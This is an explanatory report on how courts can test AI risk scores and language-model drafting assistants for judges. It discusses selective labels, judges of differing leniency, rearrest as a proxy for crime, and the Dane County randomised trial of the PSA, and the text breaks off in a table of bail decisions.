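# Testing and revising AI assistance for judges in working courts

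## What happens when a judge works with an AI system

Courts give judges two kinds of AI help. A risk assessment instrument is a formula that uses facts about a defendant, such as age and criminal record, to score the chance of a future event, such as a missed court date. A language-model assistant is a chatbot or drafting tool, built on a large language model, that a judge uses for research, summaries or draft text. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, makes the same distinction between predictive AI, which forecasts from patterns in past cases, and generative AI, which produces text.

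Risk instruments are the older type of system, and most can only loosely be called AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on their use in bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that most appear to run on classical statistics. The only advanced machine-learning system they found in real use was at Pennsylvania's parole board.

With either kind of tool, a human judge still makes the decision and signs it. A court therefore needs to know how good decisions are when the judge sees the system's output (judge-with-AI performance). The system's accuracy on its own is a separate quantity that is much easier to measure.

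### A bail hearing and a civil motion

In an invented but ordinary bail case, police have arrested a 24-year-old man for stealing a car. He has one earlier conviction, and he missed a court date last year. Before the hearing, court staff enter his details into the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used US tool that uses nine factors to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights on those factors seem to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much each fact raises or lowers the odds of an event. The developers apparently rounded the results to whole numbers, so scoring mostly means adding up points.

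The judge gets the scores and a recommendation, which she is free to depart from. She also hears from the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and sees the defendant in person, before she sets the terms of release. In some courts she can choose only a signature bond (a written promise to come back), a small cash bond or a large one. If she sets a sum that he cannot pay, he stays in jail, and nobody will learn whether he would have come back to court.

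Suppose the defendant in a contract dispute asks the court to dismiss the claim. The judge uploads both sides' papers to a language-model assistant and asks for a summary of the arguments, then the leading cases, then a draft order. The assistant returns fluent prose with citations but no score for how likely it is to be wrong, and a differently worded question might have produced a different draft. The judge decides whether to grant the motion and whether she is willing to put her name to each sentence of the draft. Sometimes a law clerk uses the tool instead, and the judge reads the clerk's memo.

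Mistakes in a draft order are also easier to detect than mistakes in a risk score. A draft can contain plainly false statements that a reader can find by checking, while nobody can tell at the time that a score is too high for a particular man. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US federal judges. One judge described a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Ten of the 11 cases in that version did not exist. Another judge had heard that a colleague's AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Tools that draw on a legal database can guard against invented cases, but it is harder to prevent wrong accounts of what a real case decided, which a reader can notice only by opening the case.

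Judges turn to AI largely because of the volume of work. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he moved to a civil court, where there is a lot of repetitive work, only because he was ready to work with AI. He said he has always pressed his staff to check everything, but his own account cannot establish how many errors the checking catches.

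### Three questions that are easy to run together

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. In their notation, *X* is the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. *U* is information available to the judge but not to the tool, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, which includes fatigue, demeanour and anything else that sways a judge without bearing much on the risk. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), the judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), and the actual outcome is *Y*.

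Researchers test how well the tool predicts by comparing *f*(*X*) with *Y*. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure when the event is rare. If fewer than 5 percent of arrestees go on to offend, a formula that predicts "no offence" for everybody is right more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers more often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that an instrument scores a random person who had the predicted event above a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If we pair defendants who missed court with defendants who came back, an AUC of 0.70 means that the one who missed court has the higher score in about 70 of 100 pairs. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA.

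Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If 200 people are each given a 20 percent risk of missing court, about 40 should miss it. An instrument can have a good AUC and bad calibration. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated instrument would make the percentages wrong but leave the ranking of defendants, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. This matters in court because a judge who reads "20 percent" takes it as the defendant's level of risk, not as a rank among defendants. Very few validation studies report calibration.

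The tool predicts better than judges if *f*(*X*) is closer to *Y*, on average, than *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*) is. *U* makes judges' predictions more accurate and *ε* makes them less accurate, but an AUC can't show which effect is larger. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases and simulated the effects of following its choices. In the simulations, crime (mostly missed court dates) fell by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing fell by up to 41.9 percent. The judges in their data had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. These results are for only one algorithm, though. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that the PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of unaided judges.

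*Judge AI* (2026) repeats earlier experiments on human judges with a language model in their place. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges had, and its formalism closely matched that of a group of students. *Judge AI* asks whether that makes the model a better judge or a worse one. Researchers studying bail can at least count missed court dates, but no similar event settles whether a ruling on a contract was right.

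The remaining question, whether judges decide better with the tool, concerns decisions and not predictions. Researchers compare what judges decide unaided with what they decide after seeing the output, and a decision may also reflect aims such as deterrence or retribution that no risk score covers. Three terms recur in this work:

- An override is a decision that departs from what the system recommended, as when the judge releases the car-theft defendant on a signature bond although the sheet recommends cash.
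- The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge's decision matches the recommendation, so a judge who follows it in 80 of 100 hearings has an agreement rate of 80 percent.
- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available evidence, as when a judge sets cash bail on a high score although the file shows that last year's "missed" hearing was a clerk's mistake.

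A high agreement rate does not by itself show that an AI system influenced a judge or that she showed automation bias. Suppose her decisions match the recommendation in 80 of 100 hearings, and would have matched it in 75 had she not seen the score. The score then accounts for a net change of five decisions. Agreement is harder to count with draft orders. A judge who keeps the assistant's result but rewrites half of its reasoning has not clearly followed or overridden it, and unless the court has kept the original draft, nobody can tell later what she changed.

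Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison from Kleinberg and colleagues to explain why researchers need all three answers. Testing whether a tool predicts is like the earliest phases of a drug trial, which test basic safety. Comparing the tool with judges is like phase 2, a medium-scale comparison with a placebo or the best current treatment. Giving it to judges and measuring the results is like phase 3. A safe drug may do nothing for the patient, and a drug that looks promising in phase 2 may disappoint in phase 3. Similarly, a score can predict fairly well but add nothing to what judges already know, or predict better than judges but be ignored by them. Laboratory studies have found something close to this last result. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but still much worse than the algorithm alone.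 In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues the same year, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice. The participants in these studies were not judges deciding real defendants' cases, so the size of the effect may be different in court.

A drug that does worse than the standard treatment in phase 2 normally goes no further, but a tool that predicts worse than judges might still improve their decisions if it makes mistakes in different cases. A formula treats like cases alike even at the end of a long day, and the judge has information that the formula doesn't use. Predicting worse than judges is therefore a reason to doubt a tool, but only a comparison of judges with and without it can show whether it helps.

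### How many judges use AI

Jaitley and colleagues have the best figures for US judges. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, chosen at random in proportion to the number in each type of court. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

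The share of judges counted as AI users depends on the question's wording. It was 62 percent when the questionnaire asked about listed tools and 49 percent when it later asked what judges used AI for. In answer to the later question, 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly.

Because the judges were selected at random, the results can be used to estimate AI use among federal judges in general, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in the selection, not for differences between the judges who replied and the 390 who did not, who may be warier of AI or busier. If none of the 390 used the listed tools, the share of users among the 502 judges selected would be 14 percent; if all of them did, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme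 is believable, but the wide range shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that the judges who did not reply resemble those who did. The survey also listed only chatbots and legal research tools, so it provides no count of judges who receive risk scores.

Most US judges sit in state courts, where data on AI use are weaker. In a 2025 survey of 443 state, county and municipal judges and court staff, 17 percent said their court was using generative AI (LawNext, *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises*, 2025). The question was about the court, so the figure may not include judges who use a chatbot on their own.

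NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI* reports on 13 one-hour interviews with state and federal judges in ten states. The AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts, a joint venture of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute, held the interviews in October and November 2025. The researchers had picked early adopters, so all 13 judges used generative AI. The interviews can show what keen judges do with the tools and what worries them, but not how common these uses and worries are. Saving time came first among the benefits, and invented cases were prominent among the risks. All 13 judges also insisted that the judge must remain the one who decides, which is evidence of what they intend but doesn't show how closely they read a draft.

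Outside the United States, the counts vary even more in what they cover. According to DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026), a 2023 UNESCO survey across 96 countries found that 44 percent of "judicial operators", including prosecutors, already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work (UNESCO, 2024). Ferrari and colleagues describe Brazilian courts building their own generative systems under strong central direction. Camargo's *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (2026) put AI in 94 percent of Brazil's judiciary, but that figure comes from a survey of public bodies and does not mean that 94 percent of judges use AI. The most recent Brazilian data, reported in December in Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026), show that judges' use had risen sharply and that only 5.5 percent systematically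 disclose it, so measuring use from published rulings would miss most of it.

A fair estimate for the end of 2026 is that more than half of US federal judges have tried a language-model assistant and at least a fifth use one every week. Both figures have probably risen since the survey, but nobody has repeated it.

Evaluation of AI tools in the justice system has not kept up with their use. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of administrative, civil and family justice in the UK, identified 45 tools in use or in development and found public evaluations for only a small minority.

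A court that wants to do better should take six steps in order. First, it chooses the outcomes by which it will judge the tool, before anyone has seen results. Second, it compares judges who have the tool with judges who do not, assigning them at random if possible. Third, it records use of the tool, keeping both the system's output and the judge's decision so that they can be compared later. *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) notes that court systems in Brazil must log such use automatically, even where the judge need not tell the parties. Fourth, the court tests how well judges review the tool's output, for example by placing a known mistake in a draft to see whether the judge catches it. Fifth, it monitors the tool after adoption, since cases, laws, users and the models themselves change. Finally, it revises its use of the tool, and may change it,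 limit it to certain cases or withdraw it.

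## Choosing what to measure

The same tool can look like a success or a failure depending on what the court counts. Suppose a court adopts a risk score and its judges start to release more people before trial. Jail days fall, but missed court dates rise because more defendants are free to miss them. The court will keep the tool if it counts only jail days and drop it if it counts only missed dates, even though neither count shows whether the judges are jailing the right people.

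A court that picks its outcomes after seeing the results can often find one that makes the tool look good. If a tool has no effect and the court checks ten unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Researchers guard against this by publishing their list of outcomes before they see the results. For their trial of an assistant in Pakistan's courts, Ash and Mehmood listed case disposal rates, judges' satisfaction with their work and quality measures built from written rulings.

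### Two kinds of wrong bail decision

A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then gets into trouble, or by jailing someone who would have stayed out of it. Researchers sort the possible outcomes in a confusion matrix, a table that crosses the judge's decision with what the defendant would do if released. "Positive" refers to the bad event or to a decision that treats it as likely, so jailing a harmless person is a false positive.

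| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble if released | True negative | False positive |
| Would get into trouble if released | False negative | True positive |

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reduce the table to one number by giving each error a cost. They set the cost of a false negative at 1 and call the cost of a false positive *ℓ*. The average cost per case is then

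*R* = *p*(FN) + *ℓ* × *p*(FP),

where *p*(FN) and *p*(FP) are the shares of all cases that end in each error. If *ℓ* is 1, *R* is simply the share of wrong decisions.

The choice of *ℓ* can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in 100 cases Judge A makes 10 false negatives and 20 false positives, while Judge B makes 18 false negatives and 8 false positives. B has the lower weighted error total when *ℓ* is 1 (26 against 30), but A has the lower total when *ℓ* is 0.5 (20 against 22). Data can't determine the right value, because *ℓ* expresses how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing someone who offends. A court should therefore choose a value or range for *ℓ* before the test.

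The court also has to define the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare cash bail with a signature bond. This differs slightly from comparing jail with release, because some defendants pay the cash and go home, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked for a hold. Their matrix also leaves out what would happen under the stricter option. If a defendant would miss court with or without cash bail, the matrix counts cash bail as the correct decision, although it would not change the outcome. Accounting for outcomes under cash bail requires stronger assumptions.

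### The missing half of the table

The court can fill in only the "releases" column. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases and releases 60 people, and police rearrest 12 of them. She has made 12 false negatives and 48 true negatives. If the 40 people she jailed would all have stayed out of trouble, she has also made 40 false positives, and 52 of her 100 decisions were wrong. If none of the 40 would have stayed out of trouble, only 12 were wrong. Her error rate is therefore between 12 and 52 percent, and more cases of the same kind would not narrow the range.

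This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates it with bail. Switching to another error measure doesn't help. The false negative rate, the share of troublesome defendants whom the judge released, could be anything from 23 percent (12 of 52) to 100 percent (12 of 12). The only certain figure is the 20 percent of released defendants whom police rearrested, and the judge could probably lower that by jailing more defendants.

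Researchers can estimate the judge's error rate by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, provided she jailed people on nothing beyond the recorded facts. In the example, 20 percent of the 40 detainees, or 8 people, would then have been rearrested, which puts her error rate at 44 percent. But if she jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, this method would wrongly treat him like the men she let go. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that some researchers make the assumption anyway and list it as a limitation. A court can avoid it by randomly giving judges the score in some cases and not in others. Such a trial can measure the difference between the error rates with and without the score, though it can't measure either rate.

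### What lenient judges reveal

Without such a trial, researchers can learn from differences in how often judges release people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) does this with bail cases from New York City. A defendant's judge there depends on the courtroom and the shift, so assignment is close to random among cases in the same courtroom and on the same kind of shift. The judges in those cases see similar mixes of defendants but release different shares of them.

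Suppose the example also includes a more lenient judge, who draws 100 arrestees from the same pool and releases 80, of whom police rearrest 20. She jailed only 20, so her group contains between 20 and 40 people who would be rearrested if released. Both groups were drawn at random, so the stricter judge's 100 arrestees should contain about the same number. Police rearrested 12 of the people the stricter judge released, which leaves 8 to 28 among her 40 detainees. She therefore made between 12 and 32 false positives, and adding the 12 rearrests puts her error rate between 24 and 44 percent. The range has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20, the share of defendants that the lenient judge jailed. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, calculate limits of this kind from the most lenient fifth of the city's judges.

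Kleinberg and colleagues used the same differences in leniency to test an algorithm. Their method starts with the people whom lenient judges released, whose behaviour is known, and ranks them by predicted risk. It then simulates jailing the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compares crime among the people still free in the simulation with crime among those the stricter judge released. Nobody has to guess how a detained person would have behaved, because the simulation only adds detentions.

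In their best-known results, Kleinberg and colleagues let the algorithm choose among all defendants, including those whom even the lenient judges jailed. They had to simulate how those people would have behaved if released, under several assumptions about what the judges knew that the data did not record. The large falls in crime or jailing mentioned earlier come from these simulations, each with the other quantity held constant. The simulations assume that the court follows the algorithm in every case, so they estimate how well the algorithm would perform alone, not how well judges would perform with its help. New York rewrote its bail rules in 2019, so the same gains may not be available there now.

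The study is more convincing about where the judges went wrong. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest, so these judges didn't simply have a lower tolerance for risk. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous.

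### Judges with other aims

A judge who understands the risk may still release a risky 19-year-old because she thinks jail does more harm to someone that age. An evaluation that counts only missed court dates will treat the release as an error if he fails to appear. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem because the evaluation leaves out something the judge values.

Studying bail in New York limits this problem because judges there are legally required to decide mainly on the basis of a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their gains remained when they allowed for judges possibly preferring to release defendants who have jobs or are married. Sentencing is harder to evaluate because punishment and deterrence are also legitimate aims, so rearrest alone can't show whether a sentence was right.

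Rambachan and Ludwig asked whether any set of values could make a judge's choices sensible. They studied the 25 New York judges with the most cases, all of whom had at least 5,000. In one version of the test, they assumed that a judge's preferences might depend on a defendant's race and age, so they grouped defendants by those traits and split each group into ten bands of predicted risk. Within each group, a judge who predicts well should release people below some level of risk and jail people above it, wherever she sets that level.

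Suppose that 45 percent of the people a judge released from the top risk band missed court, and that, on the most pessimistic estimate, 30 percent of the people she jailed from the bottom band would have missed it. No single risk threshold for jailing people fits both facts. Information that only she had doesn't explain the pattern, because the estimate already allows for it. At least 20 percent of the 25 judges failed this test by reacting too little to differences in risk.

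That finding depends on a correct list of what judges care about. If a judge hates to jail parents of small children, and such parents also miss court more often, she can fail the test even if she predicts accurately, because the data don't record who has children. A judge who passes may still predict poorly, since passing means only that some set of values could explain her choices. A court can partly avoid this problem by writing down its aims before the test. If it wants fewer teenagers in jail, it can measure the number of teenagers jailed as a separate outcome.

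### Rearrest is partly a measure of policing

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 20 of every 100 released defendants commit a new offence. Police catch half of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, so the records show 10 rearrests in one and 5 in the other. An instrument that gives these defendants risks of 10 and 5 percent is perfectly calibrated for rearrest, even though defendants in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument that critics have accused of racial bias, is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. It blames the human decision to treat a measure of rearrest as a measure of reoffending.

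A model can get better at predicting arrest while getting worse at predicting crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) works through a simplified case in which a person's address has little effect on crime but a large effect on arrest. A complex model predicted arrests better than a simple one, but under some settings it predicted crimes less well. Under those settings, a court that used rearrest data to choose between the models would have picked the worse predictor of crime.

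Researchers can correct for this in groups but not in individuals. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) divides recorded arrests by an arrest rate estimated from national surveys on crime and drug use. In the example above, 10 arrests divided by 0.5 and 5 divided by 0.25 both give 20 offences.

Another approach is to count only violent crime, on the view that arrests for it depend less on where police choose to look. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) accepts that the extra risk of arrest for racial minorities is clearest for drug and traffic offences, but says the reliability of violent-crime arrests still needs evidence.

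Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use missed court dates, which depend less on the police. Those records need checking too. For *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) read bail files from Harris County, Texas, by hand. In one file, a magistrate noted a defendant's explanation that he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

### Measures for a language-model assistant

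A court testing an AI assistant has no outcome it can count as directly as a missed court date, so it has to use indirect measures. The easiest is the number of cases closed, which courts already record and which matters to people who have waited years for a decision. But a judge can close more cases by taking the easy ones first or by dismissing claims that deserved a hearing. Time per case has the further weakness that it depends on whose time the court counts. If the assistant saves a clerk two hours of drafting but adds an hour of checking for the judge, a study that times only the drafting will report a saving of two hours instead of one. The tool will also look faster if the judge skips the checking.

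A fall in appeals is mildly reassuring at best as a sign that judges can work faster without ruling less carefully. Appealing takes money and time, so the appeal rate reflects who can afford to appeal as well as how good the rulings are. A tenant without a lawyer may accept a bad ruling, and a company with a large sum at stake may appeal a good one. In a court that mostly hears evictions, appeals could stay close to zero whatever the quality of the drafts. These limits apply to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), which takes a slight fall in appeals during the Pakistan trial as a sign that faster work had not become sloppier.

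Reversals are a better sign of error, since a higher court has looked at the ruling and rejected it. But the higher court sees only the cases that someone appeals, so reversals also have the selective labels problem. Suppose a court issues 1,000 rulings a year, losing parties appeal 100 of them, and the higher court reverses 20. After the assistant is introduced, some losing parties find its fluent drafts convincing and decide not to appeal. Appeals fall to 60 and reversals to 15. The number of wrong rulings may be the same as before, but reversals have risen from 20 to 25 percent of appeals, which suggests worse rulings, and fallen from 2 to 1.5 percent of all rulings, which suggests better ones.

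Even a complete set of appeals would be an imperfect guide. Manchanda and colleagues note that higher courts typically defer to the judge below, so they can uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. Reversals are also rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 2 to 3 percent of rulings, a trial needs about 3,800 rulings in each group, and more if one judge's rulings tend to resemble each other. Reversals often come years after the ruling, when the court may be using a different model. They are worth recording for a long-term check, but a court can't wait for them before deciding whether to keep a tool.

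A court can measure citation accuracy the same day. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites an evaluation in which leading legal research products gave false or invented material between 17 and 33 percent of the time. It also describes two federal judges who acknowledged that staff had used AI to draft orders containing such errors. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when the court had granted them.

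Correct citations don't show whether a draft is complete. Ho and Martin had an AI agent review a federal docket with 88,800 public comments on the repeal of environmental regulations. The agent produced a memo with quotations and precise references in 18 minutes, but it retrieved only the top ten results of each search. A grader could check every citation, find no mistakes and still not know if the memo had missed a major objection.

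Completeness is easier to test where a full list exists. Researchers at Stanford gave their legal search tool a task that Justice Stephen Breyer's chambers had done by hand: listing federal officials whom the president can remove only for cause. In under an hour, the tool found 93 percent of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. Scoring the tool only against Breyer's list would have counted those additions as mistakes.

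Blind expert grading comes closest to measuring legal quality. Lawyers read rulings without knowing which judges had the assistant, and they can assess reasoning and omissions as well as citations. Ho and Martin cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of other professors in roughly 75 percent of comparisons. But those answers were to hypothetical problems, and grading a real ruling requires reading the case file. *Vichara* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations of Indian appeal judgments, had legal experts rate 25 explanations from each model and did not repeat the ratings across several runs because of the effort involved. With a sample of that size, if graders accept 20 of 25 rulings, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 91 percent.

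A second language model can grade thousands of rulings cheaply. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared such grading with the assessments of experienced judges, using the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears disputes over public contracts. The judges found "cardinal errors" in the models' work and remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models in that study are now old, and their exam scores are a poor guide to current systems. The problem with using a model as a grader remains, because a grader that rewards polished prose will overlook errors hidden by that prose, and it may miss the same errors as the assistant it is grading.

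It makes sense for a model to grade every ruling and for experts to grade a random sample blind. The court can then use the sample to correct the model's marks. It should work out the correction separately for rulings written with and without the assistant, since a model may give higher marks to text that resembles its own.

### Consistency between judges

Two defendants with similar records and similar charges should get similar treatment, whichever judge they see. A court can measure this consistency from its decisions alone, without knowing what anyone would have done if released, so the measure avoids the selective labels problem. Consistency is a separate outcome from accuracy, since judges who jailed everybody would be perfectly consistent.

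Manchanda and colleagues measured consistency in 22,361 Harris County bail cases decided by 21 magistrates from 2020 to 2025. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, and a secured bond, which does. For each pair of magistrates, the researchers took a case decided by the first and compared its outcome with those of two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by the second. They repeated this about 1,000 times per pair. Magistrates matched their own decision in a similar case 76 percent of the time, but matched another magistrate's only about 55 percent of the time.

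In a separate analysis, the researchers built a simple model of each magistrate's decisions and applied the models to the same cases. The models of two magistrates produced different decisions in 94 percent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. The outcome for the 24-year-old accused of stealing a car could depend more on which magistrate heard his case than on anything in his file.

In these percentages, "similar" means similar in the court's data, which may leave out how badly a victim was hurt or a charge in another county. Before comparing magistrates, the researchers set aside the roughly 18 percent of cases that none of their good models of a magistrate could explain. They read 100 of these and traced all 100 to form errors or missing information. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but excluding them probably makes each magistrate look more self-consistent.

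The paper also treats 50 percent agreement as equivalent to guessing. That is right only if magistrates grant personal bonds about half the time, but in the full data they granted them in 17.5 percent of cases. Two magistrates who granted them at random at that rate would agree about 71 percent of the time. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is therefore better evidence than either number alone, since poor matching affects both. The gap is large enough to conclude that the choice of magistrate matters a good deal, but not exactly how much.

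Greater consistency can improve decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and following its predictions reduced crime more than following the judges' actual decisions, probably because the model kept the judges' general policy without their day-to-day variation. But a risk score can also lead judges to agree on the wrong answer. If one judge wrongly jails ten people and another wrongly jails ten different people with similar records, a tool that leads both to jail all twenty makes them more consistent but doubles their mistakes.

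## Randomly giving judges a risk score: the Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed the PSA to its bail decision-makers in only half of their hearings. This was the first randomised trial of the instrument. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran it with the county and followed each case for two years. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), show that the PSA changed some bail decisions but had no detectable effect on crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

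### The scores and the hearing

The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for new crime, but only a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) reports that the PSA's developers used 750,000 cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. Recommendations come from a separate, fixed local formula, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores with state law and the county's policies and resources. It recommends either a signature bond or cash bail, and a level of supervision for people who are released.

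*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hearings worked. A court commissioner, who does a judge's job at this stage, saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. Before each session, county staff looked up the defendants' records and entered them into the software. If the case number was even, they printed a sheet with the scores and the recommendation for the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, and if it was odd, the software blocked printing.

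Assigning cases by odd and even numbers is not quite random, but no official could think of a way to choose a case's number. The rule was also easy to enforce, because everyone in the courtroom could see that an even-numbered case had no sheet.

Hanson often asked the lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from the sheet. He told the researchers that he looked first at the missed-court score and the missed dates behind it, then at whether the person had another case pending, and then at the new-crime score. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He also paid less attention to the recommendation than to the scores, because he doubted that the recommendation was based on evidence. The trial therefore tested the whole sheet. If Hanson set cash bail after seeing it, he may have been responding to a missed court date listed there rather than to the score.

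At the same time, the county also shortened the wait for a first hearing, cut back on drug testing and began to text reminders of court dates. A comparison of 2016 with 2018 would have mixed the effects of these reforms with the effect of the PSA. In the trial, the reforms applied to odd and even cases alike.

### Why the unknown error rates cancel

Because of the selective labels problem, nobody knows Hanson's error rate with the PSA or without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this kind of trial can still measure the difference between the two rates.

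Suppose a trial has 1,000 hearings in each half. Without the score, the commissioner gives 750 people signature bonds; 190 of them commit a new crime and 560 do not. With the score, he gives 740 people signature bonds; 170 commit a new crime and 570 do not. False negatives fall from 190 to 170.

False positives are harder to count, because they are the people who got cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Let *H* be the number of people in each 1,000 who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *H*, but since the split was random, it is the same in both halves apart from chance. Without the score, 560 of these people got signature bonds, so the other *H* − 560 got cash bail. With the score, *H* − 570 did. That is 10 fewer false positives per 1,000 people, whatever the value of *H*.

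Wrong decisions therefore fell by 30 in 1,000, whatever *H* is. For example, they fell from 230 to 200 if *H* is 600, and from 380 to 350 if it is 750.

With the cost *ℓ* for a false positive and the weighted error *R* defined earlier, the general formula is

*R*(with) − *R*(without) = [*p*(FN, with) − *p*(FN, without)] − *ℓ* × [*p*(TN, with) − *p*(TN, without)].

The formula has a minus sign because each extra true negative means one fewer false positive. To use the formula, a researcher gives each hearing the value 1 if the person got a signature bond and then got into trouble, −*ℓ* if the person got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, and 0 if the person got cash bail. The estimate is the difference between the average values in the two halves.

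D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, rewrites the result using two figures that a court can count directly. These are the release rate, here the share of people who get signature bonds, and the share of failed releases, meaning the share of all cases that end in a release followed by trouble. The change in *R* is (1 + *ℓ*) times the change in the share of failed releases, minus *ℓ* times the change in the release rate. In the example, *ℓ* is 1, the share of failed releases falls by 2 percentage points and the release rate falls by 1, so the change in *R* is 2 × (−2) − (−1) = −3 percentage points.

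The proof assumes that the split is unrelated to the defendants, which is very likely because it was made by case number. It also assumes that showing the score in one case does not affect the decision in another, and that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the trial's design guarantees all of these assumptions, but it does not guarantee the last one. Hanson and the lawyers discussed the scores in open court, in front of the defendant. The commissioner also usually referred people to pretrial supervision without naming a level. Staff then applied the sheet's recommended level in even-numbered cases and used their own judgement in odd-numbered ones. MDRC (2023), a research organisation that also studied the county, confirms that caseworkers had the scores only for even-numbered cases.

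A man released on a signature bond might therefore have had more check-ins in one half of the trial than he would have had in the other, so *H* would no longer be exactly equal in the two halves. If the recommended supervision kept people out of trouble, this would have made the PSA look like a better guide to bail than it was. The trial found no benefit, and the flaw could have hidden a real benefit only if the recommended supervision worked less well than the staff's own choices.

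### What changed in the courtroom

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed an interim set of 1,891 first-arrest cases. The software had calculated a recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with Hanson's decision even when he had not seen it. (A few of the decisions may have been another commissioner's.) The counts come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper:

| Sheet and decision | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
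|---|---|---|
| Not shown: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Not shown: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| Shown: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Shown: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

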